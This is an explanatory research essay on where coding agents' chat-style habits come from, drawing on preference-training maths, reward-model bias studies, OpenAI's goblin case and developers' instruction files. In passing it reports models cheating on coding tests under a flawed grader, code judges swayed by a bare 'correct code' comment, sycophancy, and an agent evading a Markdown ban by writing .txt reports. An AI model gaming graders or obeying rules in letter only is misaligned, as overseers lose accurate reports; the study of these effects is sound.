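If training did nothing but maximise the reward, the language model would always give the highest-scoring answer. As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, an answer that 51% of raters preferred would then win every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training maximises

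average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the price of moving, so a small β allows large changes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best possible solution as follows:

1. Multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Call the result the target.
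2. Rewrite the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and the target.
3. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The best new model is therefore the target itself.

In short,

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

If the model is choosing between a decorated and a plain version of the same answer, Z cancels out of the odds (the probability of one version divided by that of the other):

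new odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β)

If a model decorates 5% of its answers before training, the odds of decoration are 5 to 95, or 0.053. With the reward gap of 0.405 and β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This raises them to about 3 to 1, so the model decorates about 75% of its answers. With β = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the model decorates about 99%.

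The table repeats the calculation for other tastes, always starting from 5%.

| Raters who choose the decorated answer | Answers decorated after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.4% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 51% | 5.2% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| 55% | 6.0% | 28% | 74% |
| 60% | 7.3% | 75% | 99% |
| 70% | 10.9% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

None of these results matches the raters' split. Xiao and colleagues show that the standard objective causes this mismatch even with a perfect reward model. Conversely, if raters mildly dislike decoration, training nearly eliminates it.

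The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, but developers can stop early. It also assumes that the two versions differ in nothing else that affects the reward. Real answers differ in content too, and a correct plain answer may well outscore a wrong decorated one. But a model can usually add headings to a good answer as easily as to a bad one, so either can get the bonus. The values of β are realistic, at least for research. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1 with one training method and started at 0.01 with another in the experiments described below.

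*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models that agree with users' false beliefs, but its first theorem covers any behaviour. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(reward / β) among the starting model's answers. Headings can therefore spread even if raters have no preference for them, as long as the answers raters like for other reasons tend to have headings.

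The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model already decorates its answers. If it never does, training has nothing to amplify. The two explanations for emojis in commit messages are therefore compatible. Imitation of human commits that follow gitmoji could account for the first few percent, and preference training for the rest.

### What people choose in chat

The largest public record of such choices comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction to the site's rankings called style control. The same post, republished under the names of Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang as *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explains the method. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, s, and fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. Style control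 adds a term for differences in presentation:

P(A wins) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ · z)

Here z contains the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and γ contains the weight of each. The length difference is divided by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

With this correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect, and Markdown had a secondary one. The analysis can't show that people voted for length itself, because longer answers may also have been better.

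*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to the analysis in April 2025. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. A positive number in the table means that answers with more of the feature tended to win, after allowing for the other features.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
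| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Bold text | 0.014 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emojis | −0.004 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |

Voters rewarded cheerfulness, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The results don't support the claim that people like emojis, because the weight for emojis is slightly negative and so close to zero that it may mean nothing. Emojis could still spread through training if cheerful answers tend to contain them, by the theorem that Shapira and colleagues proved.

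Users also favoured longer answers in more recent votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) uses comparisons that users made during ordinary conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users preferred richer formatting too. Models that often returned unformatted text, such as OpenAI's o3, ranked lower until the analysis corrected for formatting.

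All of these figures are open to doubt, because users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and presumably nobody wants to wait. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a wait with careful thought, but also that the analysis may have missed something else that slow answers have in common. The same could be true of long answers. Coding made up only 12.4% of the prompts, so most of the votes were on conversation.

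### What reward models score highly

Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing answers that differed only in format. For each feature, they collected 200 answers that had it, made a copy of each without it, and had automatic graders choose between the two. A grader that ignored the feature would pick the decorated version about half the time. The table shows results for five of the seven graders.

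| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |

These graders all favoured bold text, but they differed widely on emojis. Training against Skywork-Critic's choices would push a model towards emojis, while FsfairX's scores would push it away from them. A vendor that switched graders could therefore change how often its model uses emojis without intending to.

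Zhang and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in several large datasets and found that both people and GPT-4 favoured length, bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis. If the emojis in agents' output come from preference training, AI raters are therefore a more likely source than human raters.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined where reward models get their preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one answer had list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. On pairs written to have the same content, preference models favoured the formatted version 89.5% of the time.

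The 65.5% and 89.5% figures come from different kinds of pairs, so the difference between them is not a measure of amplification. In the training examples, the answers also differed in content, which would often have decided the choice. On the specially written pairs that tested structure, reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time, so people probably chose the list in most of those pairs too. The models disagreed with the majority more than half the time on vague answers and jargon.

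A reward model can learn to prefer formatted answers from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues removed every training example that contained bold text or lists, then added back a small number in which the formatted answer was always marked as preferred. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%, and its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

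They then used such reward models to train versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Bold text and lists became more common in the trained models' answers with every reward model, including the one trained on no examples of either. The effect was stronger when the reward model scored fresh answers throughout training than when it scored a single batch at the start. The formula predicts this amplification, but the experiment did not check the predicted percentages.

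Developers can reduce the bias, but simply deleting every example with bold text or lists removed 57% of Zhang and colleagues' data and made the reward model less accurate. It worked better to train the reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one to capture the effect of formatting, and then use only the quality score. This cut the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% with little loss of accuracy.

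*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several superficial features at once, so suppressing one pushes training towards the others. A vendor that penalised length might get shorter answers with more headings. Penalising length everywhere can also remove information the user needed.

*SteerRM* (2026) found internal features in reward models that respond to the asterisks around bold text, whatever the text is about, and that carry over from one model to another. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists length, formatting, and emojis and exclamation marks among the biases it tries to correct. One of its tests uses real Chatbot Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than the one they chose and had at least as much Markdown. People prefer decorated answers on average, but they often choose the plainer one, as they did in these votes.

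### Do graders prefer code with more comments?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers in a chat window, though some tests of reward models include code. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes one, RM-Bench, which covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Its hard cases pair a correct answer with a wrong one that is longer or has more Markdown. But these tests vary the presentation of the whole answer, and few studies address whether graders prefer more comments in the code itself.

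The closest study is *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026). In it, 73 experts compared pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem, including 765 pairs in which one version had many more comments. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). On comments, two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.93 points on average, the largest disagreement among the four qualities studied. Ratings chosen at random would differ by 1.94 points on average.

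This large difference suggests that the experts had no strong shared preference about comments for training to pick up. They didn't necessarily rate at random, since firm but opposite views would also produce a large difference. If raters split evenly, the reward gap is zero and training doesn't change the comment rate. A small team of raters could still favour more or fewer comments, and so could a model that replaces them. GPT-5 mini's ratings were further from the experts' average on comments than on any other quality.

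Programmers may nevertheless respond to comments even if they don't say they prefer them. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript problem, then gave them an AI-written solution to help them improve their own. Those whose solution had comments used more of its code, whatever their expertise. The comments may have made the code seem more trustworthy, or made it easier to understand. GPT-4 wrote the commented and uncommented solutions from different prompts, so the code itself may also have differed.

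The researchers asked GPT-4 for "meaningful comments", which excludes comments that restate the code. But they cite earlier work by Börstler and Paech in which comments made code seem more readable regardless of the comments' quality. If raters react the same way, a restatement such as "Subtract 1 from the month" would earn about as much reward as an explanation such as "Date counts months from 0".

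Stronger evidence shows that comments can sway models that grade code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether programs worked, using 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five languages. Adding a comment that read only "correct code" made the judges more lenient. GPT-4o's accuracy on incorrect Python programs fell from 63.1% to 51.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 80.7% to 65.3%. Comments that misdescribed the task made the judges stricter, and GPT-4o rejected many correct programs.

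Adding one unused function to the top of a program had no consistent effect, but adding eight reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's success at spotting incorrect Python programs from 63.5% to 46.7%.

These judges are all from 2024 or early 2025. A bare claim of correctness differs from an ordinary comment, but it is quite close to some chat-style artefacts, such as "Now fixed to handle months correctly" or the log line "✅ Date parsed successfully!", which also claim success. If a vendor used judges like these to score code during training, such lines could earn a reward even when the code was wrong. Running the code against tests would remove that advantage, since a comment can't make a failing test pass.

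Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found a related weakness in judges that choose between two pieces of code. They left the code unchanged and altered the judge's instructions, for example by adding a distracting remark or a hint that one option was longer or came from an authority. One distraction cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test-writing tasks from 77.5% to 62.5%. This shows that the judges are easy to influence, but not that they favour commented code.

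Evidence from code review on longer explanations is mixed. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) compared agents' review comments that developers found useful with those they did not accept. The unaccepted comments were about 31% longer on average and 14% longer at the median. Agents may write more about difficult or doubtful problems, so length may not be why developers didn't accept them. In an early study, *From Generic to Personalized* (2026), developers were mostly neutral or negative about brief review comments and liked step-by-step explanations. People may favour detail when they rate a comment but still pass over a long one when they have work to finish. Preference training records such ratings far more often than it records which comments people use while working.

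## Why would a habit learned in chat appear in a coding tool?

Preference training on chat answers can explain why a model decorates those answers, but not why it puts a rocket emoji in a commit message, because the raters didn't compare commits. Developers normally use the same training prompts to calculate both the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If those prompts are all chat questions, two models that give the same chat answers get the same score, even if only one of them also decorates its commits.

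Training could produce any of these models, depending on generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations that its training did not cover. Chat habits are likely to spread to some extent, because the same parameters generate all of a model's text. An agent writes a commit message as part of a command, often a few lines after a chat message to the same user. But models can also limit a habit to one kind of text. For example, an agent that fills its replies with headings doesn't put them inside a JavaScript function.

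Some of the four habits have to carry over further from chat than others. Narration still appears in the chat window, so it only has to carry over from answering questions to doing a job. Commit messages, comments and log lines are written outside the chat window. A summary file also requires the model to create a file, which it never does in an ordinary chat answer.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a style reward's effects spreading beyond the setting where the developer applied it. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked to add those words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and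 use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found most of them in one place. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

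A playful prompt could explain some of that without training, so OpenAI looked at outputs from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its high-scoring attempts more likely. It used Codex to compare attempts at the same task that did and did not contain "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score attempts containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

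OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. In an invented example, a tenfold rise could take them from 1% to 10% of answers with the prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. A habit can therefore spread through a whole product and still look like a quirk of one personality.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can strengthen such a habit:

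1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the model's outputs.
4. Developers reuse some of those outputs in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

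OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions fell in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed at once, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt.

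Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction appears twice in that prompt. It bans mentioning goblins and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo also describes what appears to be a Google employee's search of their own chat logs, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used "goblin" in several messages to the user in one day.

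### How far the goblin case carries

The case shows that a reward in one setting can change a model's behaviour in another. OpenAI's audit makes the Nerdy reward the most likely cause, but OpenAI did not report a training run without that reward, so something else in the same training may have contributed.

The goblins spread from one personality to others and from ChatGPT to Codex. Both accounts describe them in messages to users, not in commits or source files, so narration is the closest parallel among the four habits. To produce a rocket emoji in a commit message, the effect of the reward would also have to spread from messages to users into commit messages, and the goblin case provides no evidence on whether it does.

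No laboratory appears to have published a comparable trace for emojis, summary files or comments. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on eight developers' models up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. They also advise measuring tool calls separately from final answers, which few studies of chat style do.

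Two studies of smaller models come somewhat closer. *Watch the Weights* (2025) examined a sample of 3,000 training examples for OLMo, a model whose developers publish their data. Emojis were the focus of about four supervised fine-tuning examples (0.13%) and two preference-training examples (0.07%). But the study used a language model to look for examples *about* emojis, and probably did not count an answer about Python that happened to contain a tick. These figures therefore don't measure how much decoration the model learned from.

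*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) looked at which internal features preference training amplified in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the ten most amplified features included ones labelled "Code comments", "Punctuation in code" and "Formatting in code/markup". Preference training can evidently affect parts of a model that are involved in code. However, amplifying the "Code comments" feature doesn't necessarily make the model write more comments, and style was less prominent among the larger model's most amplified features.

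### When a habit stays where the model learned it

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues recreated the goblin habit in small models to find out when it spreads. They fine-tuned each model on answers that mentioned goblins, always under the same system prompt, then tested it under other prompts. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins.

| Training | Under the training prompt | Average under other prompts |
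|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "You are a helpful assistant" | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Three other system prompts | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| The same three, after earlier goblin training with no system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit learned under a generic assistant prompt spread widely, but a habit learned under certain other prompts hardly spread at all. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a model has a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training that changes this persona therefore affects behaviour under every prompt, while training under an unusual prompt may affect only behaviour under that prompt.

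Researchers tested this idea on 120 fine-tuned models, with habits involving goblins, short reasoning, agreement with users' mistakes, and cheating on coding tests. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the more the habit tended to stay confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

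One of the prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. A model trained on goblins under that sentence mentioned them mostly when the sentence was present, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, but both could be right. In the last row of the table, a model that had already learned about goblins without a system prompt was trained further under a specialised prompt, and the rate rose under every prompt. OpenAI's reuse of goblin-filled outputs as general training data could also have raised the rate everywhere, though nobody has tested that on OpenAI's models.

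If this theory is right, ordinary chat habits should spread more easily than goblins did, because most preference training presumably happens under the default persona or something close to it. The prompts behind the 39.4% average included "You are an experienced python programmer" and one for a tool-using assistant, so telling a model that it is a programmer may not be enough to turn off its chat habits.

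Zhao and colleagues tested models on ordinary user requests, answered in chat, and varied only the system prompt. They leave open what happens when the context comes from a document or from earlier turns. An agent that moves from a chat reply to a commit message keeps the same system prompt, so their result is better evidence that habits spread from one product to another than that they spread from one kind of output to another within the same product.

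Rewards can spread a habit just as example answers can. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems with a flawed grader. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to.

Vendors could probably limit this spread during training. When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing Qwen3-4B's behaviour under its default prompt, its goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. A vendor could in principle train a model to write cheerful chat answers while penalising any change to its commit messages.

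### Habits from the web

Chat-style artefacts may come from pretraining rather than chat rewards. Before any preference training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, including READMEs with emojis in their headings and programming tutorials that explain every line. A comment like "Subtract 1 from the month" would be appropriate in a lesson for beginners.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) suggests why a model might overuse features such as headings and lists even if it has learned their frequencies correctly. Users mostly ask for explanations, so the model draws on the explanatory part of its training data, where these features are much more common than in text as a whole. By the same reasoning, a request to fix a bug might lead a model to imitate tutorials more than the terse code of an old project. The paper's explanation is about prose,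 and applying it to code comments is conjecture.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) provides some direct evidence. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no preference training, used 28 Markdown features in ten essays, so chat training has some formatting to amplify. The essays also contained 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the chat version of the same model used none. Other vendors' chat models used up to 10.62 per 1,000 words, the rate for GPT-4.1. The sample is small and the comparison covers em dashes, not emojis, but it suggests that models learn the habit from web text and that later training determines how common it becomes.

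Differences between vendors also suggest that models don't simply copy these habits from the web. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' answers to the same open-ended questions. A score of 1 means that answers from different models are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and 0 means that they are as different as randomly chosen answers. The answers scored 0.905 for overall meaning, but 0.242 for use of headings and 0.101 for closing phrases. All the vendors draw on the web, so if their models simply copied it, we would expect them to end their answers in more similar ways.

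Qiu and colleagues also followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their training. The differences in formatting and in opening and closing phrases became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. Later stages widened the differences in headings but narrowed those in list density. So votes on pairs of answers can't be the only source of chat style. The example answers used in fine-tuning also contribute, and if another model wrote them, they may carry over that model's preference-trained habits, as in OpenAI's loop.

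### Rewards in coding training

Vendors also train models directly on programming tasks, often with a reward for passing tests. Cognition argues that models rewarded only for passing tests have no incentive to write good code, so they write verbose code with too much error handling. A comment doesn't change whether a test passes, so this kind of reward would not change an existing commenting habit.

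Reinforcement learning could even strengthen the commenting habit in models that use comments as working notes, because the comments then help the code pass its tests. Developers have seen a coding model start to leave long chains of reasoning in its comments during this kind of training. The model could learn to do this without anyone preferring those comments.

Rewards can also change style by accident. *Creative Priming* (2026) compared three ways of training models to give more original answers. One of them, DARLING, made answers longer and doubled the use of lists, although the goal was new ideas. A coding reward could affect comments or reports in the same way.

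Some vendors now reward style in coding sessions on purpose. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains why a single score for a whole session is too crude for this. A session can contain hundreds of tool calls, and one confusing message hardly changes the total. Cursor instead does the following:

1. It finds the message where the model could have done better.
2. It inserts a short hint at that point, such as a reminder of the tools available.
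3. It records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words.
4. It trains the model to produce those new probabilities without the hint.

Cursor used this method for coding style and for the way the model communicates. Chat may therefore not be the only place where a model like Composer 2.5 was rewarded for its style, and a cheerful message in Cursor may come as much from coding training as from chat.

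### Instructions and demand

Some emojis come entirely from the harness. The prompt of the open-source agent opencode used to include an instruction to end each commit message with a robot emoji and a credit line. Its developers deleted that instruction in *remove git bash tool coauthor message*. The documentation added in Crush's *feat* commit describes a similar default line with a heart emoji. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) gives Codex's default credit line as plain text, although Codex also adds it by instructing the model.

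Some users also want the decoration. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that users complained in August 2025 that GPT-5 lacked the personality of GPT-4o. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version of ChatGPT that could act like a friend or "use a ton of emoji", but only for users who wanted it. Such demand gives a vendor a reason to keep a cheerful style available in chat. It helps explain the same style in a log file only if the vendor uses the same model for chat and coding, and the model doesn't adjust its style between them.

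### The best explanation for each habit

No single explanation fits all the artefacts, even within one commit message.

| Artefact | Best-fitting explanation | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji in a credit line | Harness instructions | The instructions are public | Near certain |
| Other emojis | Human examples on the web, amplified by AI graders or reused model outputs | People already put emojis in commits and READMEs; GPT-4 favoured emojis as a grader, but human raters did not | Weak |
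| Summary files | Training for long agentic tasks | The files multiplied with Sonnet 4.5, even when a user's prompts stayed the same | Moderate |
| Redundant comments | Tutorials on the web, and coding rewards that don't penalise comments | Expert raters shared no clear preference about comments | Moderate |
| Cheerful narration | Preference training in chat | Chat voters rewarded length and a positive tone | Fairly strong |

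The chat explanation fits summary files least well. People who compare ordinary chat answers have no chance to reward the creation of a file, but a vendor that trains agents for long tasks has good reason to reward written notes. The habit might then spread within coding, from eight-hour tasks to two-line fixes, much as mentions of goblins spread from one personality to the rest of ChatGPT. The tone of a file like FIX_SUMMARY.md may still come from chat training.

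The large gap in comments between Claude Code and Codex is hard to explain by web text alone, so their vendors must have done something different in training or in the harness. The harness is not the only cause, because models also over-documented their patches under mini-swe-agent, without any vendor's instructions.

Narration fits the chat explanation best because it appears only in the chat window. But swings in verbosity from one release to the next suggest that vendors also adjust the habit directly.

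### Comparing a base model with its successors

Researchers can test where commit emojis come from using OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a version of the model from each stage of training. They could ask every version to write commit messages for the same 300 or so code changes, which would usually be enough to tell an emoji rate of 1% from one of 5%.

| Stage at which emojis become common | Likely source |
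|---|---|
| Base model | Text from the web |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers, perhaps written by other models |
| Preference training | Raters or reward models |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Coding or other task rewards |

The base model is difficult to compare with later versions because it continues text instead of following requests. The researcher has to show it a few sample commit messages first, and it will imitate any emojis they contain. Qiu and colleagues, who faced this problem with chat answers, used three examples, once with formatting and once without, and treated the base model only as a rough reference. For commits, the researcher could make the comparison fairer by giving the later versions the same examples.

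*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) suggests what a result might look like. It scores how closely the pattern of flattery at each stage of training resembles that of the finished model. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the scores are close to zero for the base model, 0.35 to 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.73 to 0.90 after preference training. A similar rise for emojis would count against the web as the sole explanation. But small open models may put almost no emojis in commits, in which case the test would provide little evidence about Claude or GPT.

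### Changing the harness or the reward

A simpler test is to run the same model on the same tasks under its usual harness and under a bare one, such as the 18-line loop in Ark. If an emoji disappears under the bare harness, the vendor's instructions caused it; otherwise, the model did. Some habits may get worse under the bare harness because product prompts also suppress them. Running several models under each harness would show whether a habit depends on the model or the product.

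Testing the chat explanation requires changing the reward. A researcher could train two copies of one model on the same chat comparisons, leaving out any that involve code. The first copy would get ordinary preference training and the second a version that ignores formatting. If the first copy then decorated its commit messages more than the second, the difference would have to come from the chat reward. *BA-DPO* (2026) offers a suitable method for training the second copy. In its experiments, ordinary preference training picked up annotators' bias towards length or formatting in every model and setting, and the adjusted method removed most of it.

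An even clearer version would use a symbol that people don't normally put in commits. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) put small blue diamonds in pairs of chat answers, one safe and one unsafe. The safe answer was always the preferred one, and it had more diamonds about 97.5% of the time, so a model could learn to favour diamonds along with safety. A researcher could train a model on such pairs, then have it fix bugs and commit the fixes.

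Blue diamonds in the commit messages would be strong evidence that a reward for chat answers can also affect commit messages, because neither gitmoji nor the harness would explain them. If the model used diamonds heavily in chat but not in its commits, the rocket in "🚀 Fix off-by-one error in date parser" would probably need another explanation.

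## How do developers suppress these habits?

Developers can tell an agent to avoid these habits, or have a program check what it did. Instructions can cover all four habits, but the model may not follow them. A check works even when the model ignores instructions, but it only catches what a program can recognise.

### Where instruction files live

Claude Code loads instructions from several places, which Anthropic documents in order from the broadest scope to the narrowest.

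| File | Applies to | When Claude Code loads it |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in a system folder | Everyone on an organisation's machines | At the start |
| `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | One developer, in every project | At the start |
| CLAUDE.md in the project | Everyone who works on the project | At the start |
| CLAUDE.local.md in the project | One developer, in that project | At the start, after the project file |
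| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | Work in that subfolder | When the agent first reads or edits a file there |
| A rule with a path pattern in `.claude/rules/` | Files that match the pattern | When the agent reads or edits a matching file |

Claude Code joins these instruction files together, and none overrides another. If a developer's own file has an instruction to write no comments and the project's file has one to write comments that give reasons, the model receives both and may follow either.

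Rules with path patterns save context because they load only when the agent opens a matching file, but they suit only some of these habits. A rule about log messages can load when the agent opens a source file. A rule against summary files that applies to `*.md` would load too late, because the agent would already be writing the file. That rule belongs in a file that loads at the start, as do rules for commit messages, since the agent can commit without opening any particular file.

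A developer can also type "no more summary files" into the chat. That works for a while, but the instruction may disappear when the harness condenses a long conversation. Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md after condensing, so a rule in that file remains in the conversation.

Advice about which instruction files an agent reads goes out of date quickly. On September 8, Galstian (2026) correctly wrote in *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md* that Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md. Ten days later, Anthropic released a version that does, provided there is no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. A personal CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so a developer who creates one just to ban emojis can stop Claude Code from reading the team's AGENTS.md, unless they change a setting to load both. The command `/context all` shows which files the session has loaded.

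According to Galstian, Codex joins together instruction files from subfolders, as Claude Code does, while the code editor Zed leaves them out. A team that uses several agents should therefore put its important rules in the main file.

### What projects write in them

Three studies have sorted the contents of public instruction files into topics. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025) examined 253 CLAUDE.md files and used 15 categories. The larger study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 2,303 files and used 16. The most recent, *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026), examined 3,387 files in four formats and also used 16.

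None of these studies has a category for emojis, comments or summary files. Shanto and colleagues found sections on code style in 52.6% of files and on Git and pull requests in 43.8%, averaged across the formats. But a file that specifies two-space indentation counts the same as one that bans comments, so these figures don't show how many projects try to suppress chat-style artefacts.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* provides the only direct count of emoji rules. Of 1,739 files with rules for commit messages, 1.3% (roughly 23) require emoji prefixes and 0.6% (roughly 10) prohibit them. Of the files with rules for pull request descriptions, 9.3% require brevity or set similar limits. About 62% of the repositories with instructions have a rule on documentation, but that includes rules that call for more documentation. The study gives no separate figure for code comments.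 A language model assigned the labels behind the emoji and brevity figures, and nobody corrected them for errors, so the difference of 13 files could easily be wrong.

Few public projects ban emojis, but many developers may still ban them in their personal settings. Someone who dislikes emojis in commit messages would probably put the rule in `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, which applies to every project. That file stays on the developer's machine, so these studies couldn't have counted it.

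Rules tend to accumulate. Shanto and colleagues found that developers added 685 headings for lists of dos and don'ts and deleted 145. In the 2,303-file study, 66 of 100 sampled edits added instructions and at most 19 removed any. A rule written to stop Sonnet 4.5 from creating summary files may therefore remain long after the team has switched to another model.

Instruction files in the same project can also give different guidance. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different instruction files and found different guidance in 62 (16.1%). In Dawarich, an open-source location tracker, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specify different tools for checking JavaScript formatting. Not every difference is a mistake, since half of the compared pairs applied to different parts of their projects. But if one file bans emojis and the other doesn't mention them, the project's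 style will depend on which agent a developer uses.

### Four ways to word a rule

The rules that developers and vendors have published take four main forms.

| Form | Example | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | "Default to writing no comments", from an earlier Claude Code prompt | Comments |
| Ban with a reason | No emojis, because they break PowerShell scripts and log tools; write [OK] or [ERROR] | Emojis |
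| Description of the wanted output | "Lead with the outcome", from Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 | Narration |
| Pointer to a guide | Read `docs/HOW_TO_DOC.md` before creating any documentation | Summary files |

A flat ban is short, and a reviewer can easily check whether the agent obeyed it. But the model has to infer what the ban covers. When the Cursor user banned Markdown files, the agent obeyed the wording but defeated the purpose by writing the same reports in .txt files.

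Giving the reason for a rule helps an agent handle cases the rule doesn't mention. Read literally, "no emojis" would allow the plain check mark "✓". An agent that knows symbols break the log tools has reason to leave out the check mark but keep an emoji that a web page shows to users on purpose. Yet 74.0% of the directives in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* give no reason.

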